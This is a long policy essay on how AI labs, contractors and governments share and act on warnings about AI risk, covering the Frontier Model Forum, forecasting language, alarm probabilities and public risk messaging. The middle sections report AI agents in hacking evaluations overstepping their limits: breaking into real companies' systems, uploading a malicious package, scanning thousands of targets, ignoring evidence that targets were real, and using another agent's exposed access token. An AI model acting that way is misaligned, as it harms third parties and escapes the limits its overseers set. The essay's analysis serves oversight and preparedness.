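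According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum says this has led to concrete improvements, but it has not published how many warnings members sent, how quickly they sent them, or what anyone changed as a result. A contributor to the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* pointed out that the sharing agreement is not public either. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much members use the channel. The Forum also has no inspectors or ratings.

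Labs have occasionally tested each other's models. In the summer of 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with harmful requests than Anthropic's models did. Each lab had a rival assess behaviour that it might have judged more leniently itself. But all the models were already on sale, so the tests could not warn of problems before release. In the same weeks Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary commercial access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, though it kept access open for safety testing.

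Cybersecurity has older channels for sharing warnings between competitors. American banks set up an information-sharing centre in 1999, and other industries have similar ones. A bank that detects an attack sends the centre technical details, such as the attacker's internet addresses. The centre removes the bank's name, marks how widely the alert may be shared, and sends it to the other members. A 2015 law protected companies from antitrust claims and lawsuits for sharing this kind of information, though Congress let it lapse for six weeks in late 2025.

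The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI centre on this pattern, led by the Department of Homeland Security. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has suggested that the Frontier Model Forum could meanwhile be the contact point between its members and national security agencies. The pattern fits best when an outsider attacks a lab, because the lab is then a victim, like a bank that reports an attack. It fits less well when a lab's own agent breaks into another company, because the lab would be reporting on itself.

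### One contractor and four labs

The incidents involving Irregular gave the labs a reason to use such a channel. Irregular is a Tel Aviv company with about 45 employees that tests unreleased models for hacking ability. In one scenario, it told models to attack a fictional company whose name turned out to match a real website. The instructions said there was no internet connection, but there was, and a few models broke into the real site. The labs and Irregular gave their accounts separately:

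| Lab | When its model broke in | When the lab knew | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January, and from April | 24 July for three incidents, August for the January one | 30 July and 9 September |
| OpenAI | No date given | 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | No date given | Late July, according to Irregular | 5 August |
| Google | May | Late July, according to Irregular | 18 September |

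Accounts differ over who warned whom. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told all four labs in late July. But Anthropic found its own incidents and told Irregular about them on 27 July. According to OpenAI's August statement, Irregular told OpenAI two days later and mentioned related incidents at other labs.

The accounts also differ over whether this was one problem. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces it to a single scenario, but Anthropic's first three incidents came from three different scenarios. In one, the model uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and in another it scanned about 9,000 targets. All three involved the open connection, but not all involved the matching name. Constantin concludes that the events reveal more about managing a supplier than about losing control of models.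 That seems too generous to the models, because by September Anthropic had withdrawn part of its first explanation after finding that its models had disregarded good evidence that their targets were real.

Disclosure depended largely on the press. According to The News, Meta made its statement on the day The Information reported the break-in. Google confirmed its own cases only after a report in The Wall Street Journal. It had notified the authorities and made sure the affected companies knew, but did not think the hacks required public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Irregular wrote that it timed its account to follow comments from "all relevant customers". CyberScoop covered that account in mid-August, five weeks before Google commented, though Irregular may have edited the undated page since.

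The labs that disclosed first faced scrutiny from members of Congress. In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) told Meta that its disclosure raised "fundamental questions" about its safeguards. The Office of Representative Casar pressed Anthropic over an incident that had gone unnoticed for about three months. Google faced no such questions about its cases in August because nobody in Congress knew of them. This scrutiny is the downside of sharing in the payoff table, and Google avoided it by staying silent for seven weeks.

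### What a shared alert would have changed

An alert in July could not have prevented the break-ins of January, April or May, which nobody had noticed at the time. If Anthropic had spotted the January break-in when it happened and warned Irregular's other clients, Irregular could have closed the connection before the later ones.

Anthropic stopped its hacking evaluations on Thursday 23 July but did not tell Irregular until the following Monday. Irregular usually completes a round of tests in two to three days, so another lab's model could have gone through the same faulty environment in the meantime. No one has reported that this happened.

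On 25 July, the UK AI Security Institute started a hacking evaluation with internet access deliberately switched on, and models from OpenAI and another lab went beyond the limits of the test. In one case, OpenAI's model found and used an access token that the other lab's agent had left in public view. The institute thinks one possible cause is that nobody had told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet. After its own incidents, Anthropic similarly judged that Claude would probably have stayed offline if the prompt had stated which systems were in scope. Anthropic published this conclusion on 30 July, two days after the institute had detected the problem and stopped the test.

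An alert on Friday 24 July might have led the institute to postpone the test or rewrite its instructions. It might also have made little difference, since it could have arrived too late in the day and the prompt already ruled several systems out of bounds. Still, the institute was about to take a risk similar to one that people at another organization had just learned about.

A shared alert would also have made the search easier. Irregular says that such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's first search missed the batch of runs that contained the January case. If the labs had told each other which scenarios had an open connection, they could have searched runs of those scenarios first. The public would have heard in August about a fault at one supplier that affected four labs, rather than what looked like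 a series of separate escapes.

All four labs belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, but neither they nor Irregular have said that anyone used the Forum's channel. It may have been unclear whether the channel covered this case. A contractor's faulty test environment is not obviously a weakness in a model, a threat to one or a dangerous capability, although a model attacking real companies comes close to being a dangerous capability.

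### Rules that make sharing lawful and useful

The first safeguard is to keep alerts narrow. An alert should describe a flaw, how to check for it and how to fix it, and leave out release dates, prices and training methods. Each lab should decide for itself how to respond. These limits keep the exchange clearly distinct from an agreement to restrict supply. If the labs think they all need to pause, they should take the question to a government, which can give them legal protection.

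In the Irregular case, a few sentences on 24 July would have been enough to warn other labs that some of this contractor's test environments had live internet access, although the prompt said otherwise, and that models had attacked real systems from them. The warning would also have needed to ask labs to stop the tests and check the network logs back to January, and to say that the cause was not yet known, since Anthropic's first explanation did not hold up. The transcripts could have followed later. Irregular wants labs and contractors to agree in advance how to share transcripts, because they may contain victims' data and details of unreleased models.

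A neutral host should send the alert, since a lab that gets a warning from a competitor will wonder about the motive. The Forum has the legal arrangements for this, but its members fund it and it excludes some labs that need the warnings. The host should remove the sender's name but keep the contractor's, so recipients know which tests to stop. Recipients may guess the sender anyway, but anonymity at least keeps the name out of forwarded emails and court filings, which makes sending a warning less risky.

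Governments should receive the alert at the same time as the labs. The institutes run similar tests, and a regulator that knows about a warning can later ask whether the labs acted on it. This gives the warning some of the force that the NRC gave to INPO's warnings. One objection, in the Forum's brief, is that labs will share less if joining the exchange exposes them to legal reporting duties. INPO's arrangement with the NRC suggests an answer. The government can receive the alert in confidence and agree not to treat it as a formal incident report, without changing any duty to report the underlying event.

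Contractors need to share warnings too. Irregular worked for all four labs, so it was better placed than any of them to see the pattern, but it held back its account out of respect for its clients' disclosure processes. Labs could write contracts that allow a tester to warn all its clients and the host within a day of finding a fault in its own systems, without naming the client whose model revealed it.

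## Writing a warning that a government can act on

Governments have often received correct warnings and done nothing useful with them. An alert between labs can be short because the engineers who receive it know what to check. A minister reading the same alert may not be able to tell whether it describes a nuisance or an emergency, or what she could order anyone to do about it.

### Why correct warnings fail

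Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) is the classic study of such a failure. She distinguished signals (evidence of a particular danger) from noise (evidence that is irrelevant or points elsewhere). In September 1941 Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into areas and report which ships lay in each. American codebreakers read the message weeks before the attack of 7 December. In hindsight, it looks like preparation for a bombing raid, but it reached Washington among many Japanese requests for news of ships in other ports and stronger signs of an attack on South-East Asia. Some of that noise was accurate, since Japan attacked Malaya and the Philippines at almost the same time.

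On 27 November 1941 the War Department warned General Walter Short, the army commander in Hawaii, that hostile action was possible at any moment, and told him to take whatever measures he thought necessary without alarming civilians. Short thought the main danger was sabotage, so his men parked their aircraft close together to make them easier to guard. This also made them easier to destroy when the bombers came. Short reported his sabotage alert to Washington, and nobody there told him that he had misunderstood the warning.

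*Analysis, War, and Decision* (Betts, 1978) traces major intelligence failures mainly to the psychology of leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates, and argues that better analysts would not solve this problem. Betts also thought that the usual remedies create new problems. For example, if analysts always report the worst case, leaders soon learn to discount their warnings.

Betts gives the example of the October 1973 war, when Egypt and Syria surprised Israel. The Israeli command had thought an attack more likely that May than it did in October. When no attack came, the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility with his colleagues, and he could not persuade them in October, when he was right. Even a good warning can damage credibility in this way, because an attacker who sees the other side prepare may call off the attack, which makes the warning look mistaken.

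Always predicting calm is safer for an analyst's career than warning of a crisis. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950, denied every year that war was coming, and said he had been wrong only twice. His forecasts were correct about 95 per cent of the time, but they were no help in 1914 or 1939.

The political scientist Christoph Meyer puts more of the responsibility on the people who warn. *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019) treats a warning as an attempt to persuade, which can fail because officials don't notice it, don't believe it or don't act on it. Meyer studied cases from Rwanda in 1994 to Crimea in 2014 and concluded in *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics* (2020) that writers on the subject overestimate how many real warnings governments received. Many warnings were vague or heavily hedged.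 Officials also hear warnings from many groups, usually with a request for money, so they look for what each warner stands to gain.

The most effective warners tended to know the decision-makers personally and to have a record of good analysis. They also understood what the decision-makers cared about, shared their broad political outlook, and were willing to risk their own careers. A correct warning may therefore go unheard if it comes from someone with a different outlook. Meyer advises people whom officials distrust to work through someone the officials trust, such as a scientist on an official committee. He also advises them to find out which earlier crisis officials have in mind. Before Covid-19, for example, European governments planned for influenza, while many Asian governments had deadlier viruses in mind.

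Meyer does not excuse leaders who ignore warnings, and Betts may well be right that leaders matter most. But lab scientists and civil servants can change what they write, even though they have no control over a minister's psychology.

### The Frisch–Peierls memorandum

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, wrote a warning that led a government to act. Physicists had discussed a uranium bomb for a year, and most thought it impractical. *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* described a possibility that others had overlooked, a bomb made of almost pure uranium-235. This form makes up about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium.

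Frisch and Peierls worked out how large a piece of uranium-235 would explode. When a neutron splits a nucleus, the nucleus releases more neutrons, which can split other nuclei, but in a small piece too many escape through the surface. They estimated that a neutron would travel 2.6 centimetres on average before it hit a nucleus, and that a sphere would sustain the reaction if its radius exceeded 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 centimetres. They estimated that such a sphere would weigh about 600 grams, and that a 5-kilogram bomb would release as much energy as several thousand tons of dynamite.

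The technical paper came with a plain one for officials, which gave the critical size as about a pound and said that the blast would probably destroy the centre of a big city. Frisch and Peierls admitted that nobody had tested any of this. They said the one real uncertainty was the critical size, which scientists could settle as soon as they had separated a little uranium-235. They asked the government to start on at least that step at once, because separation would take months even in the best case and Britain could not wait to start until Germany had a bomb. They also told the intelligence services what to look for, including German purchases of uranium and the whereabouts of Klaus Clusius, the chemist who had invented the best method of separation.

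Their estimate of the critical mass was nearly 30 times too small. They had overestimated by a factor of three how readily a neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus, so the true distance between hits was three times longer than they had assumed. The critical radius grows in proportion to that distance and the mass with the cube of the radius, which made the error in the mass about 3³. But they had told their readers which number to doubt, and their advice to separate a small sample and measure it was still the right first step, whether a bomb needed half a kilogram or fifteen.

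The physicist Mark Oliphant passed the paper to Henry Tizard, who headed a government committee on air warfare. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, Tizard asked George Thomson of Imperial College to set up a committee to investigate. Frisch and Peierls could not join it because they were refugees, so Thomson used them as consultants. In July 1941 the MAUD Committee, as it was known, reported that a bomb with about 11 kilograms of uranium-235 would be as powerful as 1,800 tons of TNT and that Britain could have the material for one by the end of 1943.

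The findings made slow progress in Washington. Britain had sent its papers to Lyman Briggs, who chaired the American uranium committee. Oliphant flew to the United States in August 1941 and, by his own account, found that Briggs had locked them in his safe without showing them to the committee's members. Oliphant then took the case to other physicists, including Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, presented the British conclusions to President Roosevelt on 9 October. Roosevelt told him to find out whether the United States could build a bomb and what it would cost.

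Roosevelt had received a less definite warning two years earlier. A letter that Albert Einstein signed in August 1939 told him that powerful bombs of a new type might become possible, but not how much uranium one would need or when it might be ready. The letter led to Briggs's committee, which began with $6,000 for experiments. The comparison is not entirely fair, because physicists knew much more by 1941. Still, the British papers gave a government far more to plan with, but even they needed someone to get them past a single official.

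The memorandum is a troubling model in one respect. Frisch and Peierls acknowledged that they had no evidence of a German bomb project, but they advised the government to assume there was one and to build a bomb in response. Germany never came close to having a bomb. An official who warns that a rival state may soon gain a decisive AI system, and who recommends building one first, could likewise help start the race she fears.

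### The parts of a usable warning

Frisch and Peierls supplied nearly everything an official needs. They made a specific claim and explained, step by step, how the harm would come about, so that other scientists could look for a mistake. They said what they were sure of and what result would change their minds. They asked for a decision and explained why it could not wait. But they did not say explicitly how likely the harm was. A minister who must choose between this danger and five others needs that estimate and needs to know how good the evidence behind it is.

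The best-known AI warning has almost none of these parts. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". It achieved its purpose of showing publicly that many prominent people shared the concern. But a minister who fully agrees with it still doesn't know what action to take.

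A writer who wants a decision has to choose one route to harm and one official who can act on it. The warning below, written at the end of November 2026, is for the minister responsible for a country's public computer systems. The percentages are invented.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Claim | By the end of June 2027, an AI agent that a lab is training or testing will break into a system belonging to one of our public agencies. |
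| Mechanism | Labs give agents difficult tasks and internet access, sometimes by mistake. An agent that cannot finish a task by permitted means may look for a way into outside systems. One entered an Australian government portal in June 2026. |
| Likelihood | About 30 per cent. |
| Confidence | Low. We have a few disclosed cases and some government tests, and the labs hold most of the records. |
| What would change this | We would go below 10 per cent if outside reviewers found no unauthorised access in three months of the labs' logs. We would go above 50 per cent if two more governments reported cases. |
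| Decision | Name one office that labs can reach at any hour, with authority to take an agency's system offline. |
| Deadline | 31 January 2027. The office needs two months to train its staff, and every month without it leaves a notice to whichever inbox a lab happens to find. |

This warning is much narrower than the one it replaces. A signatory of the 2023 statement might object that the new warning omits extinction. That is a loss, though the office would also be useful in a worse emergency. A separate warning about extinction would need its own mechanism and its own decision, perhaps to create a legal power to halt a training run. It would also have to report how widely experts disagree about the likelihood of extinction.

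Choosing which decision to ask for takes judgement. Meyer observes that warners lose credibility when they propose something officials consider politically impossible. But in early 2020, British officials at first thought a lockdown inconceivable and hardly studied it. Meyer thinks Imperial College London's epidemic model was so influential partly because it showed how deaths might develop under each policy being discussed. A warning can do the same on a small scale by giving two or three options and the expected result of each, including one option that goes further than the minister wants.

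### Words and numbers for likelihood

In March 1951 an American intelligence estimate said that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the people responsible for the estimate, what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The planner was startled, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds.

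In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls that he then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording what odds they had meant by it. The lowest answer was 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20. They had argued over the text and agreed on it without noticing how differently they judged the danger.

Kent and a colleague drew up a chart that assigned each phrase a range of odds. They reserved "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate. Other analysts, whom Kent called the poets, objected that the chart gave language a bogus precision, and he dropped the idea of printing it in every estimate. The poets were right that a number can make a guess look like a measurement, but readers who are given only a word will guess at a number themselves.

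Later evidence supported Kent on the main point. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officials what odds they attached to common phrases. They largely agreed on "probably". Analysts most often put it at 75 per cent and policy officials at 70, and nearly nine in ten of each group answered within ten points of their group's figure. Only about half agreed that closely on "possibly", and answers for "serious possibility" fell into two clusters. Policy officials generally chose somewhat lower odds than analysts, so a warning may sound weaker to the official who reads it than the analyst intended. Wark conceded that people who disliked using numbers probably did not return the questionnaire, so real agreement may be lower.

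"Could" also has no agreed meaning, and it is common in AI warnings. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) cites 2023 US Senate testimony by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and summarizes him as believing that AI systems could enable large-scale biological attacks by 2025 or 2026. The date makes the warning more useful than most. But those years have arrived and nobody can tell whether the warning was right, because "could enable" has no agreed test and the warning included no probability.

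Climate scientists have had the same difficulty with the general public. The IPCC defines "very likely" as at least 90 per cent and "very unlikely" as at most 10. David Budescu and colleagues showed people in 24 countries sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probability they thought each one meant. Readers' estimates for both phrases were too close to 50 per cent, and they took "very likely" to mean much less than 90 per cent. Their estimates were more accurate when the sentence gave the numerical range next to the phrase than when they had only a table of definitions to consult.

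Intelligence services now use official yardsticks much like Kent's chart, but the ranges still differ.

| Phrase | Kent's chart | British intelligence | American intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% | 95–100% | 95–99% | Not used |
| Highly or very likely | 87–99% | 80–90% | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely or probable | 63–87% | 55–75% | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Unlikely | 20–40% | 25–35% | 20–45% | 0–33% |

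An event with a 60 per cent chance is "likely" to a British or American intelligence analyst but not to a climate scientist. An AI institute employs scientists and reports to security officials, so its staff should always write the number beside the word.

A warning should state the likelihood of an event and the forecaster's confidence in that estimate in separate sentences. A forecaster might estimate a 30 per cent likelihood from hundreds of similar cases, or from three cases and a hunch. The second estimate could change greatly with next week's evidence, and an official should plan for that. American intelligence standards do not allow analysts to state a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers easily confuse the two.

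### When an alarm is probably false

The likelihood in an AI warning will often come from a test, and people easily misread test results. Suppose an AI institute's test catches 90 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of safe ones, and that 2 per cent of models are dangerous. Among 1,000 models, 20 are dangerous, and the test catches 18. It also flags 49 of the 980 safe models. Of the 67 alarms, only 18 are right:

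P(dangerous, given an alarm) = (0.90 × 0.02) ÷ (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) = 0.018 ÷ 0.067 ≈ 27%.

A minister who hears that a test "catches 90 per cent of dangerous models" may think that a model it flags has a 90 per cent chance of being dangerous. The brief should give her the actual chance, which is 27 per cent in this example.

It should also state the assumption that 2 per cent of models are dangerous, because the result depends heavily on it. An expert who puts the share at 20 per cent would conclude that the same alarm is right 82 per cent of the time. Two advisers who agree about the test could therefore give the minister very different advice, and she might wrongly think they disagreed about the test.

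A second test helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it has the same error rates but its errors are independent, a model that fails both tests has an 87 per cent chance of being dangerous. Two tests that share a faulty scoring program would tend to flag the same safe models, so the second alarm would add little.

Whether a government should act on an alarm that is probably false depends on how the cost of acting compares with the loss it might avoid. Let *C* be the cost of acting, which the government bears whether or not the danger is real, *L* the loss that acting would avoid if the danger is real, and *p* the probability that it is real. Acting avoids an average loss of *pL* and costs *C*, so it is worthwhile when *p* is greater than *C* ÷ *L*.

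Suppose that delaying a model by a month costs £50 million and would avoid £500 million of harm if the model is dangerous. A delay is then worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 10 per cent, and for a flagged model it is 27 per cent. A government that delayed all 67 flagged models would spend £3.35 billion and avoid £9 billion in harm. It would also have delayed 49 safe models, whose developers could each truthfully complain that the government had been wrong.

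*L* is the loss that the action avoids, which may be far less than the whole harm. If other companies are about to release similar models, a month's delay might prevent only £150 million of the damage. Acting would then pay only if the probability were above 33 per cent, so the same alarm would no longer justify the delay. Writers of warnings tend to dwell on how bad the harm would be and say little about how much of it the proposed measure would prevent.

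The rule gives poor guidance on disasters that have never happened. Nobody knows *p* within a factor of ten, and if *L* is large enough, almost any claim can justify almost any measure. The mechanism is the best protection against this, because sceptics can attack its specific steps. *C* is uncertain too. It should include the harm a hasty regulation might do and, as Elazar found, damage to the credibility of the next warning.

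Waiting for better evidence is also risky. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (CNAS, 2025) points out that AI develops faster than governments normally make policy and that effective safeguards take time to prepare. CNAS, a Washington research centre, opposes burdensome regulation of AI, so its objection to a wait-and-see approach carries some weight. The calculation suggests that officials can handle this tension by setting a separate probability threshold for each response before any alarm arrives, which is the idea behind triggers. A small step such as opening a contact office is justified at a very low probability of harm, while a drastic one such as halting a lab's work requires a much higher probability.

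### Officials as readers

The best experiment on whether evidence changes what governments do comes from Brazil, where mayors have considerable power over local policy. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) randomly invited some of the 1,818 mayors at a convention to a 45-minute session about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. The mayors who attended also received a printed summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked local officials whether their municipality sent such letters.

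In the comparison group, 32 per cent introduced the letters. Attending the session raised the chance by 10 percentage points, but only 38 per cent of the invited mayors went, so being invited raised it by about 4 points on average. That is a good result for one session, but the letters were cheap and easy to introduce, while a minister who delays an AI model makes enemies. The researchers acknowledge that a plain recommendation might have worked as well without the evidence.

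In a separate experiment, 764 Brazilian officials, most of them mayors, estimated the effect of a programme for young children and then saw the result of a real study. On average they moved their estimates towards the result, and they moved them further when the study was larger. About a quarter did not change their estimates at all. Someone trying to warn an official like that would probably do better to approach a different official than to improve the argument.

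Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville found that policymakers adjusted their beliefs more after good news about a programme than after bad news, and took too little account of how uncertain the results were. Hjort and colleagues found little sign of a preference for good news, though their data could not rule one out. If Vivalt and Coville are right, warnings start at a disadvantage, and writers need to state their confidence bluntly for officials to notice it.

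Direct evidence about AI warnings is much weaker and comes mostly from people who want them to succeed. Leticia García Martínez is a policy adviser at ControlAI, a British group that campaigns to prevent superintelligent AI. Between late 2024 and May 2025, García Martínez briefed more than 70 British legislators. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez's account of the meetings, reports that 80 to 85 per cent of the legislators were only somewhat familiar with AI. Most had only a few staff, none of whom had time to study the subject. The legislators liked being able to ask basic questions. One was confident that a company's board would stop any system that posed an unacceptable risk.

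García Martínez found that legislators demanded proof when she said that AI might cause extinction, but wanted to know more when she listed famous people who had signed the 2023 statement. She also learned to leave out detail, because legislators have to explain their position to others in their own words. Their response to the list fits Meyer's point about credibility, but it is slightly worrying, because a legislator who trusts a list of names has no way to judge the next warning, which may come with different names.

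One in three of the legislators she met agreed to support the campaign publicly. lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports that it had 125 supporters in the British and devolved parliaments by May 2026, and rates ControlAI very highly in a comparison with eight other campaigns. Members of an allied group wrote the report and declare the conflict of interest. Unlike the Brazilian study, it has no comparison group, and legislators who accept a briefing may already be more concerned than the rest. Signing is also a smaller commitment than voting. The campaign has gone a little further than signatures. In March 2026, MPs proposed an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of AI systems in an emergency, but the House of Commons had not considered it by early May.

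Some legislators told García Martínez that the heads of AI companies exaggerate the danger to attract investment. In 2023 Andrew Ng, who co-founded the AI research team Google Brain, argued that large companies were stirring up fear of extinction to get rules that would hurt their open-source competitors. Members of the UN's scientific panel take the risks seriously, but they cautioned against "apocalyptic" rhetoric when they presented their brief on AI agents in September 2026.

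García Martínez replies that scientists with no stake in the companies give the same warning, and that some employees risked millions of dollars in shares to speak out. That is a good answer to the charge that the whole concern is marketing, but it doesn't settle whether a particular lab's warning is sound when it comes with a request. The labs have plenty of chances to make such requests. Using official records, lgonza counts 530 meetings between British ministers and the AI industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025. At the technology department, industry voices outnumbered all others by almost nine to one.

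An official can judge a lab's warning partly by who would bear the cost of the measure it requests. She should be suspicious of a lab that asks for a licence only large companies could afford, even if the danger is real. She can place more trust in a lab that delays its own product, though a better reputation may make up for the lost sales. In either case, she should ask for the test results and have the AI institute repeat the most important test. This will be easier if she already knows the people involved. Wasil and colleagues recommend that a government agency interview lab employees regularly, so that its staff know what is normal before a warning arrives.

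## Telling the public about a risk before harm occurs

Unlike a minister, most members of the public cannot check a warning by requesting the test results and questioning the people who ran the test, and they will give the subject a few minutes at most. Governments still have three good reasons to talk to them before anything goes wrong. The first is consent, which requires some understanding of the subject. Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin argue in *Informing public perceptions about climate change* that people struggle to decide which climate policies to support without some grasp of the science, and the same is true of AI laws. The second is readiness, because officials have no time to explain an instruction once people need to follow it. The third is trust, which is easier to earn while little is at stake.

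Winning support for a policy can conflict with keeping the public's trust. A ministry that wants support for an AI law may be tempted to use whichever message frightens people most. It might get its law, but people who later decide that the ministry exaggerated will be slower to follow its instructions.

### Finding out what people already believe

People interpret what they hear about a danger using their existing beliefs about how it works. In the 1990s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed the mental models approach, a procedure for discovering those beliefs before writing anything. Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues describe it in their 2002 book *Risk Communication*.

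Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground and can cause lung cancer, shows why the procedure is useful. According to *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public*, in Issues in Science and Technology, householders assumed that radon contaminated a home permanently, like toxic waste. In fact it decays within days, so a house soon becomes safe once a builder stops more gas from collecting. Someone who thinks the damage is permanent has little reason to test for radon, and a leaflet of cancer statistics would not correct that mistake.

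Suppose a government wants to prepare people for an AI agent breaking into a hospital appointment system. The survey figures below are invented.

1. Specialists draw an expert model, a diagram of everything that affects the outcome. Arrows run from the agent's task and its internet access to the break-in, from the hospital's monitoring to the length of the outage, and from the outage and patients' own behaviour to any harm. The team also asks patients what they would have to decide, such as whether to travel to an appointment.
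2. Interviewers ask 20 to 30 people an open question, such as what they know about AI getting into computer systems. Only then do they ask about parts of the diagram that the person has not mentioned. If one person in ten holds a certain belief, the chance that at least one of 25 randomly chosen interviewees holds it is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93 per cent.
3. Interviews reveal which beliefs exist but not how common they are, so the team puts them to several hundred people as true-or-false statements. Perhaps 55 per cent agree that AI can break into a computer only if someone tells it to, while 4 per cent think they could stop it by switching off their phone. The message should deal with the first belief.
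4. The team writes a draft: "AI companies test programs that use the internet on their own. Some have got into other organisations' computers, although nobody told them to. If this stops our appointment system, come as planned unless we tell you otherwise."
5. A few patients read the draft and say whatever comes to mind. One may wonder whether "programs" means the apps on her phone, so the team changes the word. It then gives the new draft and an ordinary leaflet to randomly chosen groups and compares what people say they would do in an outage.

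The interviews can also correct experts' assumptions. In Kenya, food-safety specialists could not understand why farmers rejected a disinfectant dip for chicken carcasses until interviews revealed that shoppers were afraid of the disinfectant. AI specialists should not assume that the public is ignorant of the risks, either. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), eight experts checked which failure each scenario illustrated. Members of the public then raised a wide range of risks, although earlier work had suggested that most people knew of only a few.

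*Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication*, a review of studies up to early 2014, found more than 100 that used the method but only 12 that compared the resulting message with another one. All 12 found some benefit, usually in readers' knowledge, but only five assigned readers at random. Seven of the 12 were American, and at least one of the book's four authors took part in each of those seven. The interviews are probably still worth doing, because a ministry can complete 25 of them in a few weeks.

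### What surveys show about AI

Survey answers about AI depend heavily on the question. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel. Half said they were more concerned than excited, up from 37 per cent in 2021, and 10 per cent said they were more excited than concerned.

The Seismic Foundation, which wants stronger public pressure over AI risk, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that 31 per cent were confident AI would benefit humanity, but respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. In various polls, around 60 per cent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, so many people worry about this without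 giving it much priority.

Surveys word their questions about AI differently. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked respondents in several countries to place AI on a seven-point scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk". *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) asked Americans whether they agreed that humans may become unable to turn off sufficiently advanced AI. The same person could choose the middle of the first scale, agree with the second statement and tell Pew that she was more concerned than excited. Anyone comparing these surveys could therefore think opinion had changed when only the wording had.

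Measuring how the summer's incidents affected opinion would require asking similar samples the same question before and after July. Hou and colleagues finished collecting answers in May, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a March survey of people who had chosen to attend a book talk at Harvard. The best clue from after the Hugging Face break-in is Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), which reports that most members of its American focus groups in August had never heard of the incident. Officials who assume that the public learned something from July are probably wrong.

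### Which messages change minds

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its present harms or about its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Throughout, participants were more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe. These results are evidence against the common criticism that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI already does.

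This is good evidence that people can worry about both after reading a few headlines. It is weaker evidence about parliaments and newspapers, where time spent on one subject leaves less for another.

A longer text can also change views, at least briefly. Hou and colleagues gave 97 Americans articles that warned of large-scale dangers from AI, including a comparison with nuclear weapons, and these readers' views changed substantially. Another 718 people read neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems. Some versions described the software in human terms, for example by referring to how the models "think" rather than to the mechanisms behind them, but this made little or no difference to readers' views. Everyone answered straight after reading, and the researchers excluded people who failed a reading test, so casual or repeated reading could have different effects.

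Trippenbach and colleagues tested which themes would mobilise 1,063 people. Jobs and children did best, and extinction came last in every demographic group. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. They therefore want campaigners to build demand for regulation by talking about everyday harms.

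Engagious ran its first groups on 28 and 29 July with conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reaction as they listened. Liberals found warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. On 13 and 20 August, the script described the Hugging Face break-in instead. Listeners then found catastrophic risks much more plausible, and many were horrified. Engagious's summary doesn't give the number of participants or name a client. Engagious also changed other parts of the script between the rounds, including adding an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction, so the break-in may not fully explain the stronger reaction.

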